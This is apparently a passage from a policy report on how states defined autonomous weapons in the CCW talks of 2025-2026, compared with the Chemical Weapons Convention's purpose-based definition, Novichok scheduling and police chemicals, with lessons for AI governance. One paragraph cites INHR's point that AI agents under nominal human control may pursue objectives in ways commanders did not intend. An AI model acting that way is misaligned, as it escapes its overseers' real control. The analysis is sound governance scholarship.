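Some delegations also wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed to do. China proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would exclude, in its example, an autonomous munition that lights up a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. India and Israel preferred the shorter "designed to". Norway replied that most weapons are designed to have a physical effect that armies use for several purposes, and that the designer's intention is hard to prove. The Chair mentioned the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was very effective against tanks.

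Chemical weapons law suggests that a definition based on purpose can work, but the CCW's own experience with one is discouraging. Its Protocol III defines incendiary weapons as those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Governments have used this wording to argue that the Protocol does not cover white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke, even though white phosphorus causes severe burns. India acknowledged that the phrase had caused disagreement but thought that "designed to", without "primarily", would avoid the problem.

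The adopted opening sentence refers to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Russia and South Korea therefore got a reference to death, but it describes what the system can do. The Chair confirmed this in the understandings he read out, which also ruled out a test based on a system's purpose. A drone that destroys an empty radar station is covered if it could have killed the crew. A device that can only jam the radar is probably not covered, a result Belgium had worried about for cyber and less-lethal weapons. China's battlefield light could still be covered if it found its own targets.

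### Two meanings of "identify"

Delegations that wanted to restore "identify" in September 2025 did not all mean the same thing by the word, although the change seemed like a small technical correction. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht explained to the meeting that some delegations meant developing a target profile, a description of what the weapon should look for, while others meant recognising something on the battlefield that matches a profile.

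Suppose engineers give a drone a profile of a tank, based on its shape and engine heat, and the drone searches a valley for anything that matches. If identifying a target means developing the profile, the engineers did it and the drone is not an autonomous weapon, but if it means recognising a match, the drone did it. The ICRC warned that under the first meaning, the text could cover only systems that set their own target profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do.

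On the last day of that session, the Chair used the ICRC's language to propose restoring "identify" and explaining it in a subparagraph. France feared that defining "identify" would fail as defining "lethal" had. The December draft dropped the explanation but kept the rule that a system is still covered if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The rule doesn't mention the first meaning of "identify", but it makes that meaning hard to defend. Under it, the drone in the valley is covered even though the engineers wrote its target profile.

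The return of "identify" was still a setback for states that wanted a broad text, because a system now has to identify, select and engage a target to meet the definition. Norway called accepting this a big concession. South Africa wanted to go further and cover only systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping this would make it easier to hold people accountable. Norway agreed that autonomous weapons should identify targets reliably, but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons that could not. The rules would then not have applied to the worst of these weapons.

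### Which components belong to the system

Modern weapons often depend on radars, satellites and software that also serve other purposes. Israel feared that the original phrase, "functionally integrated", would bring such outside sources of information into the definition, and suggested "integral" components instead. The United States wanted to refer to components "whose integrated functions" enable the system to attack, so that no single component had to perform all the functions. Russia and Mexico valued the original phrase because it did not require the parts to be in one place. Russia wanted to cover systems whose units for attack, target selection and command are separate. India was concerned about civilian research because many of the components have more peaceful uses than military ones.

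The Chair replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and was less likely to sound different across languages. Delegations accepted it for different reasons. Israel welcomed the change, which eased its concern about the "potentially broad scope" of the old phrase. Pakistan could accept the new phrase on the understanding that it covers components in separate units, and South Africa liked it because it allowed for a broader set of systems. The United Arab Emirates suggested that the old phrase was technically more precise and the new one perhaps broader.

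Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the meaning did change. He reads functional integration to mean that a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to operate. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the June draft. Under the adopted text, the station and the battery may well be "operating together".

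Sari also thinks the word "capable" broadens the scope significantly. Read literally, he says, it could cover individual parts of a network just because they can contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to check that new weapons would be lawful to use. Under the literal reading, those states might also have to review sensors that are not weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the drafters intended this consequence, though he does not think a broad approach is necessarily a flaw.

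His argument about "operating together" is the stronger of the two. Under the adopted sentence, the test is whether the combination is capable of killing, and a weather station on its own is not. But officials still have to decide which combination to assess, and the new phrase helps them less with that than a test of necessity did. The Chair's statement that the meaning is unchanged shows what he intended but not what the other delegations intended, because Israel and Pakistan accepted his words with different scopes in mind.

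### One group of targets or several specific ones

In August 2026 the Chair proposed changing the exclusion in subparagraph A to refer to a "specific target or specific group of targets". He considered the extra "specific" a matter of style. The ICRC, like Bangladesh, wanted "group of specific targets" instead. It feared that the Chair's wording would exclude a weapon from the text when a commander had chosen only a category of target, such as tanks in general.

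Pakistan thought the problem was more than word order. Armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics, and the first sentence of subparagraph A said that a weapon is still covered when a person defines targets this way. If such a group also counted as "specific", the second sentence would cancel the first. Pakistan added that this would leave out the systems that had concerned the Group most.

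The Chair replied that the word "group" is unnecessary in "group of specific targets", since each target has to be specific anyway. Mexico and Pakistan were willing to drop "group" and proposed "specific target or targets", which Austria preferred to the Chair's wording. Russia opposed the ICRC's word order but would accept the Chair's version for the sake of consensus.

Norway at first called the relationship between the two sentences "constructive ambiguity" that states could deal with later. The next morning, after discussions with other delegations, it offered a more exact interpretation, which is recorded in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Under this reading, a weapon is excluded from the definition if the operator has chosen one particular vehicle, or a collection of targets in the same place at the same time, such as a convoy of tanks on a certain road. A weapon is covered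 if the operator has chosen three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, or if the "group" is all enemy vehicles. Norway accepted the Chair's wording on this basis. When the Chair explained the phrase at the end of the week, he gave a particular formation as an example of a specific group, which was close to Norway's example of a convoy.

Brazil also objected to the exclusion because the situation can change after an operator chooses a specific target and before the weapon strikes. Civilians have little time to move into the area if a missile arrives within a minute, but plenty if a drone searches for its target for two days. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude a weapon only if the operator also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

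The Chair shortened this to "the moment of engagement", which satisfied few delegations. Singapore pointed out that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will hit. China said this had been true of some weapons since the First World War. Britain preferred "circumstances", and the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". Singapore wanted to require only that operators "take into account the anticipated circumstances".

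Delegations even disagreed about whether the added condition would widen or narrow the definition. Nigeria and Belgium opposed it because they thought it would exclude more weapons. Turkey opposed it because it would cover more weapons, and was right about the logic, since a second condition makes the exclusion harder to meet.

### Three weapons under the changing text

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to a target after launch, so a pilot can lock it onto one tank and turn away. The December draft probably excludes this missile because the pilot selected the target, although the missile's sensor has to keep finding the tank by itself. The June draft clearly excludes it. This fits American policy, which treats such missiles as semi-autonomous because a human operator chooses the targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But if the exclusion also required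 the pilot to determine "the moment of engagement", a strict reader could count the missile as an autonomous weapon.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds something to attack and then crashes into it. Operators can send one after a particular vehicle or tell it to attack any tank in an area of 20 square kilometres. The June draft excludes a drone sent after a particular vehicle, even if the search takes two days, and Brazil complained about this. The draft covers a drone told to attack any tank, unless the tanks in the area count as a "specific group".

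Are the weapons covered, if nobody approves the final strike?

| Weapon and task | December 2025 | June 2026 | June text plus "the moment of engagement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one tank | Probably not | No | Yes, read strictly |
| Loitering munition sent after one vehicle | Probably not | No | Yes, if it decides when to strike |
| Loitering munition sent after any tank in an area | Yes | Yes, unless the tanks are a "specific group" | Yes |

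The third weapon is a network in which a radar on a hill sends data to software that chooses targets and assigns each one to the best placed of three missile launchers, which also have simple radars of their own. The characterization covers this network because the software chooses the targets. It would not if an officer chose every target, however the parts were connected. Even though the network is covered, it is harder to say what belongs to it.

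Under Sari's reading of "functionally integrated", the hill radar is part of the weapon system only if the launchers need it. The launchers can fire using their own radars, so a state could exclude the hill radar from the system. Under "operating together", the hill radar is part of the system whenever its data helps choose a target. The weapon system might be one launcher and the hill radar in the morning, and another launcher with its own radar in the afternoon. The difference matters if the state has to test the system before using it, because testing a launcher is much easier than testing every combination the network could form.

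Australia said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. The software in this example does more, because it chooses the targets itself. But if it only sent a ranked list of targets to another program that always picked the first, its owner could call it decision support. Neither "functionally integrated" nor "operating together" clearly settles that case.

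### Human judgement and control

The text's main restriction also depends on a compromise term. The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The US Defense Department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and campaign groups ask for "meaningful human control", which suggests that a person must be able to direct or stop the weapon. The draft includes both "judgement" and "control", and replaces the disputed adjective "meaningful" with "context-appropriate".

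Delegations then disagreed about how "judgement" and "control" relate to each other. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the African Group said that judgement must come first and inform control. Britain preferred "control and human judgment", arguing that only people exercise judgement but states can build measures of control into their systems. Turkey wanted to restore a sentence saying that human control does not mean constant direct control. Cuba wanted "meaningful human control" in the characterization itself.

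Cuba's proposal might have had the opposite of its intended effect. If only systems without meaningful human control counted as autonomous weapons, a government could claim to have such control and argue that the whole text did not apply to its weapon. Cuba wanted control to be an additional condition for excluding a system, which would have avoided part of this problem, but governments would still have argued about control before reaching the rules on it.

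The December draft makes the phrase more concrete with a list of measures. States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
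- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- restrict it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

These measures are easier to check than the "context-appropriate" standard. An inspector could find out whether a loitering munition has an abort button and how long it can search. But the draft sets no maximum duration or area, and the word "should" makes the measures recommendations. One army could let the munition search an empty desert for ten minutes, another could let it search near a town for two days, and both could say that their limits suited the context.

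Supporters of the list linked it to other provisions. In the United Nations transcript of the following days' talks, Pakistan argued that commanders can judge a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can hold someone accountable afterwards only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Russia had already said in the same meeting that it was unclear what these concepts meant or how to apply them, though it was willing to define them. The Chair kept them in his draft of 3 September and added wording to clarify what they required. Chile still regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as the others.

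INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, raised the problem that AI agents can remain nominally under human control while pursuing their objectives in ways the commander did not intend or expect. A stop button does not solve this, because a commander who does not notice the problem has no reason to intervene. The phrase "judgement and control" is broad enough to cover the problem, but armed forces would need a more detailed rule to know how to deal with it.

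### How precise to be before negotiating

Austria warned in September 2025 that a low-quality definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States answered that the Group needed quality and consensus and could achieve both. A year later, Ireland called it "futile" to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations. Ireland thought there was too little time to find such precise language, "if it even exists".

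Austria and Ireland were closer than these statements suggest. Both wanted a broad text and opposed making the characterization depend on lethal force, and by August 2026 Austria was ready to compromise for the sake of the package. They differed mainly in how much they expected a provisional text to influence later ones. Pakistan took Ireland's side, arguing that no instrument under the Convention had started with a perfect description of its subject. Subparagraph C supported this view because it allowed states to change the characterization later.

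In practice, the wording is hard to change because the Group works by consensus, so a state that likes the existing words can refuse to replace them. Norway said that a ceiling is hard to change once states have set it. It therefore preferred a description that was too broad, which negotiators could narrow once they knew what the rules would require. This argument is persuasive for a text that imposes no duties of its own. Including a harmless missile-defence system has little effect at that stage, whereas a state whose weapon is already excluded has no reason to agree to include it later.

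Czechia, by contrast, feared that a broad characterization could automatically include missile defense systems, which have only seconds to react. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control. But a government that buys these systems might not want to rely on later negotiators sharing Norway's view.

The United States and Russia objected more strongly to what would follow from the characterization than to the characterization itself. The United States called agreement on it "a tremendous advance" and was flexible on several phrases. Russia insisted on lethality and also wanted to be sure that the text covered weapons with separate components, which made it broader. But the United States opposed the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, which it considered unclear and already covered by other rules. Russia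 wanted to delete a paragraph on investigating incidents, which it saw as interference in states' internal affairs.

Neither government wanted new binding rules, and both argued that existing law was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. A state in this position can accept a fairly broad definition as long as it can still block any duties attached to it. Agreement on paragraph 25 is therefore weak evidence that states were close to a treaty.

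Reactions to the final draft were restrained. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and said it would be hard to accept anything weaker, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the adopted report as "significantly watered down", but added that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

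### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had a large majority. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the Group's text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

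The General Assembly, where states can vote, had already shown similar support. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York. In November 2025 its First Committee backed the next resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. But these resolutions are not binding and cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

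Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a treaty proposal changed during the conference. His newsletter comes from Lex International, which favours such a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates reportedly said. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

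On Friday the delegates considered a "framework protocol", but none of them seemed to know what the term meant. The Convention is itself a framework, with five protocols on particular weapons. During the night, the treaty's supporters accepted a series of nouns, each weaker than the last.

How the proposed mandate changed

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | A legally binding protocol |
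| Friday afternoon | negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. "Elaborate" solved this problem because it can mean either writing a treaty or working out a document in more detail. "Instrument" can also mean either a binding protocol or a political declaration. Løvold calls the result a process with "no clear content and no settled legal status".

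The new mandate goes a small step beyond that of 2023, which asked only for "elements of an instrument". The experts now have to write the instrument, and they can start from the characterization they have already adopted. They have until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The report adds that the conference left the Group to recommend whether the document will be legally binding, and that the United States or Russia can block that recommendation.

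## Chemical weapons defined by purpose

In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Norway opposed a definition based on the designer's intent, because intent is hard to prove. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, nevertheless defines chemical weapons by purpose. Its definition covers toxic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. But the same article permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" without defining the term, and governments have argued since the 1990s about how far that permission goes.

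### How Article II works

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it came from or how it was made.

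The Convention permits toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes, and for protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may also use them for purposes that do not depend on the toxic effect "as a method of warfare", such as burning poisonous rocket fuel for thrust. The last permitted purpose is law enforcement.

When a chemical is a weapon

| Chemical and use | On a schedule? | Chemical weapon? |
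|---|---|---|
| Chlorine that a waterworks uses to disinfect water | No | No |
| The same chlorine in a bomb | No | Yes |
| A few grams of a nerve agent for testing gas masks | Yes | No |
| Fifty tonnes of that agent, supposedly for testing masks | Yes | Yes |

The last row partly answers Norway's objection. Nobody can observe a government's intention directly, but inspectors can weigh what it has stored, and 50 tonnes is far more than any laboratory needs to test masks.

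The definition also treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, so a government cannot avoid the ban by inventing a new way to hurt people. Under the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, by contrast, critics of white phosphorus have to show that a shell's makers "primarily designed" it to burn.

The schedules in the table are three lists, annexed to the Convention, that determine which chemicals governments must routinely declare and which facilities inspectors visit. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. States consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a listed poison (OPCW (2019)). OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it is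 listed.

A gap in the schedules matters less than a gap in the European Commission's original list of AI techniques, because an unlisted chemical avoids only routine declaration and inspection.

### Adding the Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists allegedly developed, and it was not on any schedule. A second poisoning with the same agent, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, was fatal. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

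The agent was a chemical weapon from the start, because it was toxic and murder is not a permitted purpose. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed the chemical that Britain had reported (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

States can change the schedules more easily than the rest of the treaty. Any member can propose a change. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal, and then its Executive Council of 41 member states considers it. The Council's decision stands unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the Conference of all the member states decides.

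How the Novichok agents reached Schedule 1

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Guatemala and Russia raise the idea of changing the schedules, but no state makes a formal proposal |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose two families of chemicals |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus, and Russia dissociates itself without blocking it |
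| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and four of Russia's five groups, by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The two sides disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. The joint proposal described families of molecules in which four side chains could vary, each with up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle's calculation starts from 879 possible chains, leaving out those that form rings. Two of the four positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are interchangeable, which gives 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. Together:

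880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11 molecules

Russia's versions of the same families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each chain and covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the broad version could include substances with fairly low toxicity, much as EU governments complained that the Commission's list of AI techniques covered ordinary software. But a chemist could make a molecule that the narrow version didn't cover by lengthening a chain.

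The Director-General found that one of Russia's five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* quotes a summary of the February meeting that attributes the rejection of Russia's package to a lack of consensus. Russia eventually withdrew the disputed group, and the Conference adopted everything else together. The compromise combined the two lists, so it did not need a phrase that each side could interpret differently.

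The new entries describe molecules and never use the word "Novichok", which OPCW documents from the period also generally avoid. The omission probably made the text easier for Russia to accept, since Russia could agree that a molecule was dangerous without admitting who had developed it.

Listing the chemicals brought them under the Convention's inspections and its particularly strict declaration rules for Schedule 1, as Costanzi Research explains, but it did not make the attacks any more illegal. The OPCW's staff told governments what to declare and later added data on some of the chemicals to the database that laboratories use to identify samples.

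Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head, said the change "demonstrates the adaptability of the convention to changing threats", according to Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first*. The definition is more adaptable than the schedules, which had not changed since 1997 and took 27 months to update after the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered the Novichoks as early as 2011, but had no information they could verify.

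The new schedules soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. Laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed, even though the entries covered some 300 billion molecules. The general purpose criterion covered it without amendment.

Even so, the definition could not establish who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put questions to Russia through the Convention's clarification procedure, and Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address them. When Kelle wrote, the 45 states had not gone on to request a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected violation. He doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial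 evidence.

### "Law enforcement including domestic riot control"

The Convention defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly causes sensory irritation or disabling physical effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Tear gas is the usual example. Police may use such agents for "law enforcement", but Article I forbids states to use them "as a method of warfare". The Convention defines neither phrase.

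The negotiators had started with narrower wording. According to the editorial *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 1994), the chairman's first complete text permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". By 22 June 1992, the wording in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) was "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which applied "domestic" only to riot control.

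This change covered a large disagreement. A minority of governments wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that might go beyond customary policing. In 1984, the United States had proposed leaving non-lethal chemicals for domestic policing out of the definition of a chemical weapon. Other governments wanted to allow only domestic policing, which would exclude uses such as the firing of CS tear gas in the Vietnam War. One state, which the editorial does not name, needed to protect its practice of executing people with toxic chemicals. All of them could accept "law enforcement" because the term did not specify whose law it meant or where a state could enforce it.

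Meselson and Perry Robinson attribute the phrase to the negotiating deadline of August 1992, writing that there was no time for anything better. But the phrase was already in the June draft. By the Conference on Disarmament's draft of 10 August, seven weeks later, the negotiators had edited nearby paragraphs, for example by replacing "substance" with "chemical", but had not changed this one. Seven weeks is a short time for a treaty of more than 170 pages, including annexes, but the governments wanted different things, and more time might not have changed that.

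The ban on riot control agents in warfare is also open to two readings. Since the Convention singles these agents out, a government could argue that the general purpose criterion does not apply to them and that armies may use them for anything short of a "method of warfare". Or the ban could emphasise what the criterion already prohibits. Meselson and Perry Robinson find more support for the second reading, because Article II counts temporary incapacitation as a toxic effect. They give the example of artillery shells full of CS, which a state could keep under the second reading only by maintaining that they were for law enforcement.

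Chemicals for other kinds of law enforcement are less restricted than tear gas, although they may be much more dangerous. *“Law Enforcement” and the CWC* (2002), a later editorial in the same journal, compares the rules for the two.

What the Convention requires of police chemicals

| Rule | Riot control | Other law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Types and quantities fit the purpose | Yes | Yes |
| No use as a method of warfare | Yes | Yes |
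| Chemicals that states may not use | Any on a schedule | Only those on Schedule 1 |
| Effects must wear off quickly | Yes | No |
| The state must declare the chemical's name | Yes | No |

### The Moscow theatre and the years after it

In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces ended the siege by filling the building with an aerosol of a fentanyl-type opioid, a class of drug that doctors use for pain relief and anaesthesia. The US State Department later said that 129 hostages had died, LatestLY reported.

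Russia could argue that the operation complied with the Convention. It was enforcing its own law on its own territory, fentanyl was not on Schedule 1, and states did not have to declare such a chemical in advance. Critics could reply that a drug that kills so many of the people being rescued is not of a type consistent with rescue. Article II supports both arguments, and the member states did not choose between them for 19 years.

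The 2002 editorial appeared two months after the siege. It repeated a definition from the journal's March 1997 issue, under which law enforcement means action within a state's jurisdiction to enforce its national laws and never includes a method of warfare. That definition would stop a government from gassing rebels in a civil war on the grounds that they were breaking its laws. But it would not have settled the Moscow case, because Russia had jurisdiction over the theatre and the dispute was about the chemical. The editorial also made a more relevant proposal, that states should declare the chemicals they hold for law enforcement. Other governments would then have known about the opioid before anyone used it, and could have asked how Russia meant to control the dose.

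The states did not adopt either idea. Williams reported for SciDev.Net that a 2013 review conference dropped a section on incapacitating chemicals from its final document. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has also urged states to declare the types and quantities they keep, and to confirm that the Convention bans all toxic chemicals as a method of warfare.

### The vote of December 2021

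Australia, Switzerland and the United States eventually drafted a decision on spraying drugs, such as fentanyl, that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord. In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference declares that this use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

The OPCW's scientific advisers supplied the reasoning. A drug that is safe in an operating theatre can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because it spreads unevenly, people react to it differently and police need it to work fast. A concentration that knocks out a gunman at one end of a hall can kill a hostage at the other. The advisers also held that these drugs are not riot control agents, since their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. The decision therefore applied the existing rule on types and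 quantities, without needing to amend the treaty.

OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors. There was no consensus, so the Conference voted on 1 December. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and India, Pakistan and South Africa abstained.

When consensus looks unlikely, a member can ask for a vote, and the chair then spends 24 hours trying to find an agreement. If that fails, a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting" (Quinn, 2021, *OPCW: 26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Abstentions do not count as votes, so the decision passed with 85 out of 95, or 89 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 86 votes out of 128 and failed by one.

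Russia responded that OPCW bodies can take decisions only by consensus and that this decision would have no "legal or practical meaning" (TASS). The first claim contradicts the Convention, which allows decisions by vote. The second has some merit, because the OPCW cannot compel Russia to follow the decision. Pakistan did not dispute that voting was allowed, but its ambassador warned that deciding without consensus would lead only to "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

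Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered. He said in another TASS report that there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them useful in farming and medicine. But the decision is about spraying people in the course of law enforcement, so it does not restrict those uses. A list would also have encouraged police forces to look for a chemical that was not on it.

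Supporters of the decision disagreed about its legal force. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that law enforcement agencies were forbidden to use the chemicals in aerosol form. South Korea, another co-sponsor, told the Conference that the decision "does not create any obligations" and only identifies a common understanding. The words "is understood to be" are compatible with both views. But ten parties voted against the decision, so it hardly counts as an agreement among all the parties under the Vienna rules.

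The decision does not mention darts or injections, so a government could still claim that a dart containing an opioid is a law enforcement tool. It does not require states to declare what they hold. It also leaves "method of warfare" undefined, which could matter if soldiers wanted to use a disabling chemical against fighters hiding among civilians.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published a Ukrainian investigation into the use of CS against Ukrainian positions near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 (Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). The investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped a CS grenade from a drone. International laboratories confirmed that the chemical was CS, and Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series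 of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026).

The laboratories could identify the CS but not the people who dropped it. The conclusion that Russian troops were responsible is Ukraine's own, although the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met the organisation's standards. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page document, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to stop.

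A month earlier, according to the Russian news site Vesti, the same envoy had accused Ukraine of breaching international norms by using toxic chemicals, including riot control agents. Both governments therefore treat tear gas on the battlefield as illegal, and they dispute who used it. Dropping a tear gas grenade on a trench is so clearly a "method of warfare" that the lack of a definition for the term has not given either side a useful defence. The rule has failed to stop the attacks because nobody has been able to enforce it.

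### What the law enforcement exception lacked

The same organisation, with the same voting rule, took about two years to deal with the Novichok agents and 19 years to deal with sprayed sedatives, so having a body that can decide is not enough. In the Novichok case, a formal proposal from three states started a procedure with fixed steps, criteria for judging each chemical and a 90-day limit for objections. No such procedure existed for deciding what "law enforcement" means, so governments that liked the ambiguity could let the question drop, as happened in 2013.

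The possibility of a vote may have mattered even when no vote was held. Russia could delay the joint proposal by objecting in April 2019, but it could not block it alone, because two-thirds of the Conference could still have adopted it. This gave Russia a reason to give up one of its five groups in exchange for the other four. In the CCW, a state in the same position can block a proposal by refusing to agree to it.

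Voting also caused political problems. Pakistan's ambassador recalled that the annual Conferences used to work by consensus. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and CBW Events notes that this came "at a political cost". Several states now abstain from OPCW votes to protest the lack of consensus. The sponsors of the 2021 decision may have found it easier to force a vote because others had already done so.

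Verification requirements also differ. Governments must declare their Schedule 1 chemicals and admit inspectors, and they must at least name their riot control agents. They don't have to declare other law enforcement chemicals or open them to inspection, so outsiders may not learn which ones a government holds until it uses them.

### What the comparison offers for AI

Several papers on AI governance use the Convention as a model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes the OPCW among its case studies and notes that the Conference can suspend the rights of a state that does not resolve compliance problems. The Conference did this to Syria in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions (The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* (2021)). Quinn reports that by the end of November 2021, Syria had completed none of the measures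 required to regain its rights.

By the end of 2021, states had destroyed over 98 per cent of their declared chemical weapons stockpiles. This is a great achievement, but the system has done much less well with chemicals that governments conceal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is therefore too generous in arguing that the chemical model works even when harmful uses are hard to tell from legitimate ones and production is easy to hide.

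The comparison is closest for hardware, because chips, like precursors, are physical goods that have many harmless uses and that inspectors can count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls precursor control a strong analogy for controlling computing power, and OPCW inspections a precedent for checking hardware, though it warns that all such analogies have significant limitations.

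Autonomy is much harder to inspect than a chemical. Laboratories could agree on the Salisbury poison because a molecule has the same structure wherever somebody tests it. Suppose investigators recover a drone from a battlefield, and a software setting determines whether an operator has to approve each attack. The wreck might show that the drone could attack without approval, but not which setting the army had chosen. The army's engineers could also use a software update to remove this capability from its other drones before inspectors visited the depot, and restore it afterwards.

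The rule on types and quantities would not help much either. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent is evidence of a plan to use it, but an army can copy a targeting program onto a thousand drones at almost no cost, so the number of copies is weak evidence of the army's intentions.

Governments also agree less about what to ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chemical weapons as "considered too dangerous for any legitimate use", but few governments see AI or self-guiding missiles that way. Negotiators who borrowed the general purpose criterion would have to agree on a list of permitted purposes, and a single entry such as "national security" could cover almost any system a government wanted to keep.

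## Technical terms in cyber agreements

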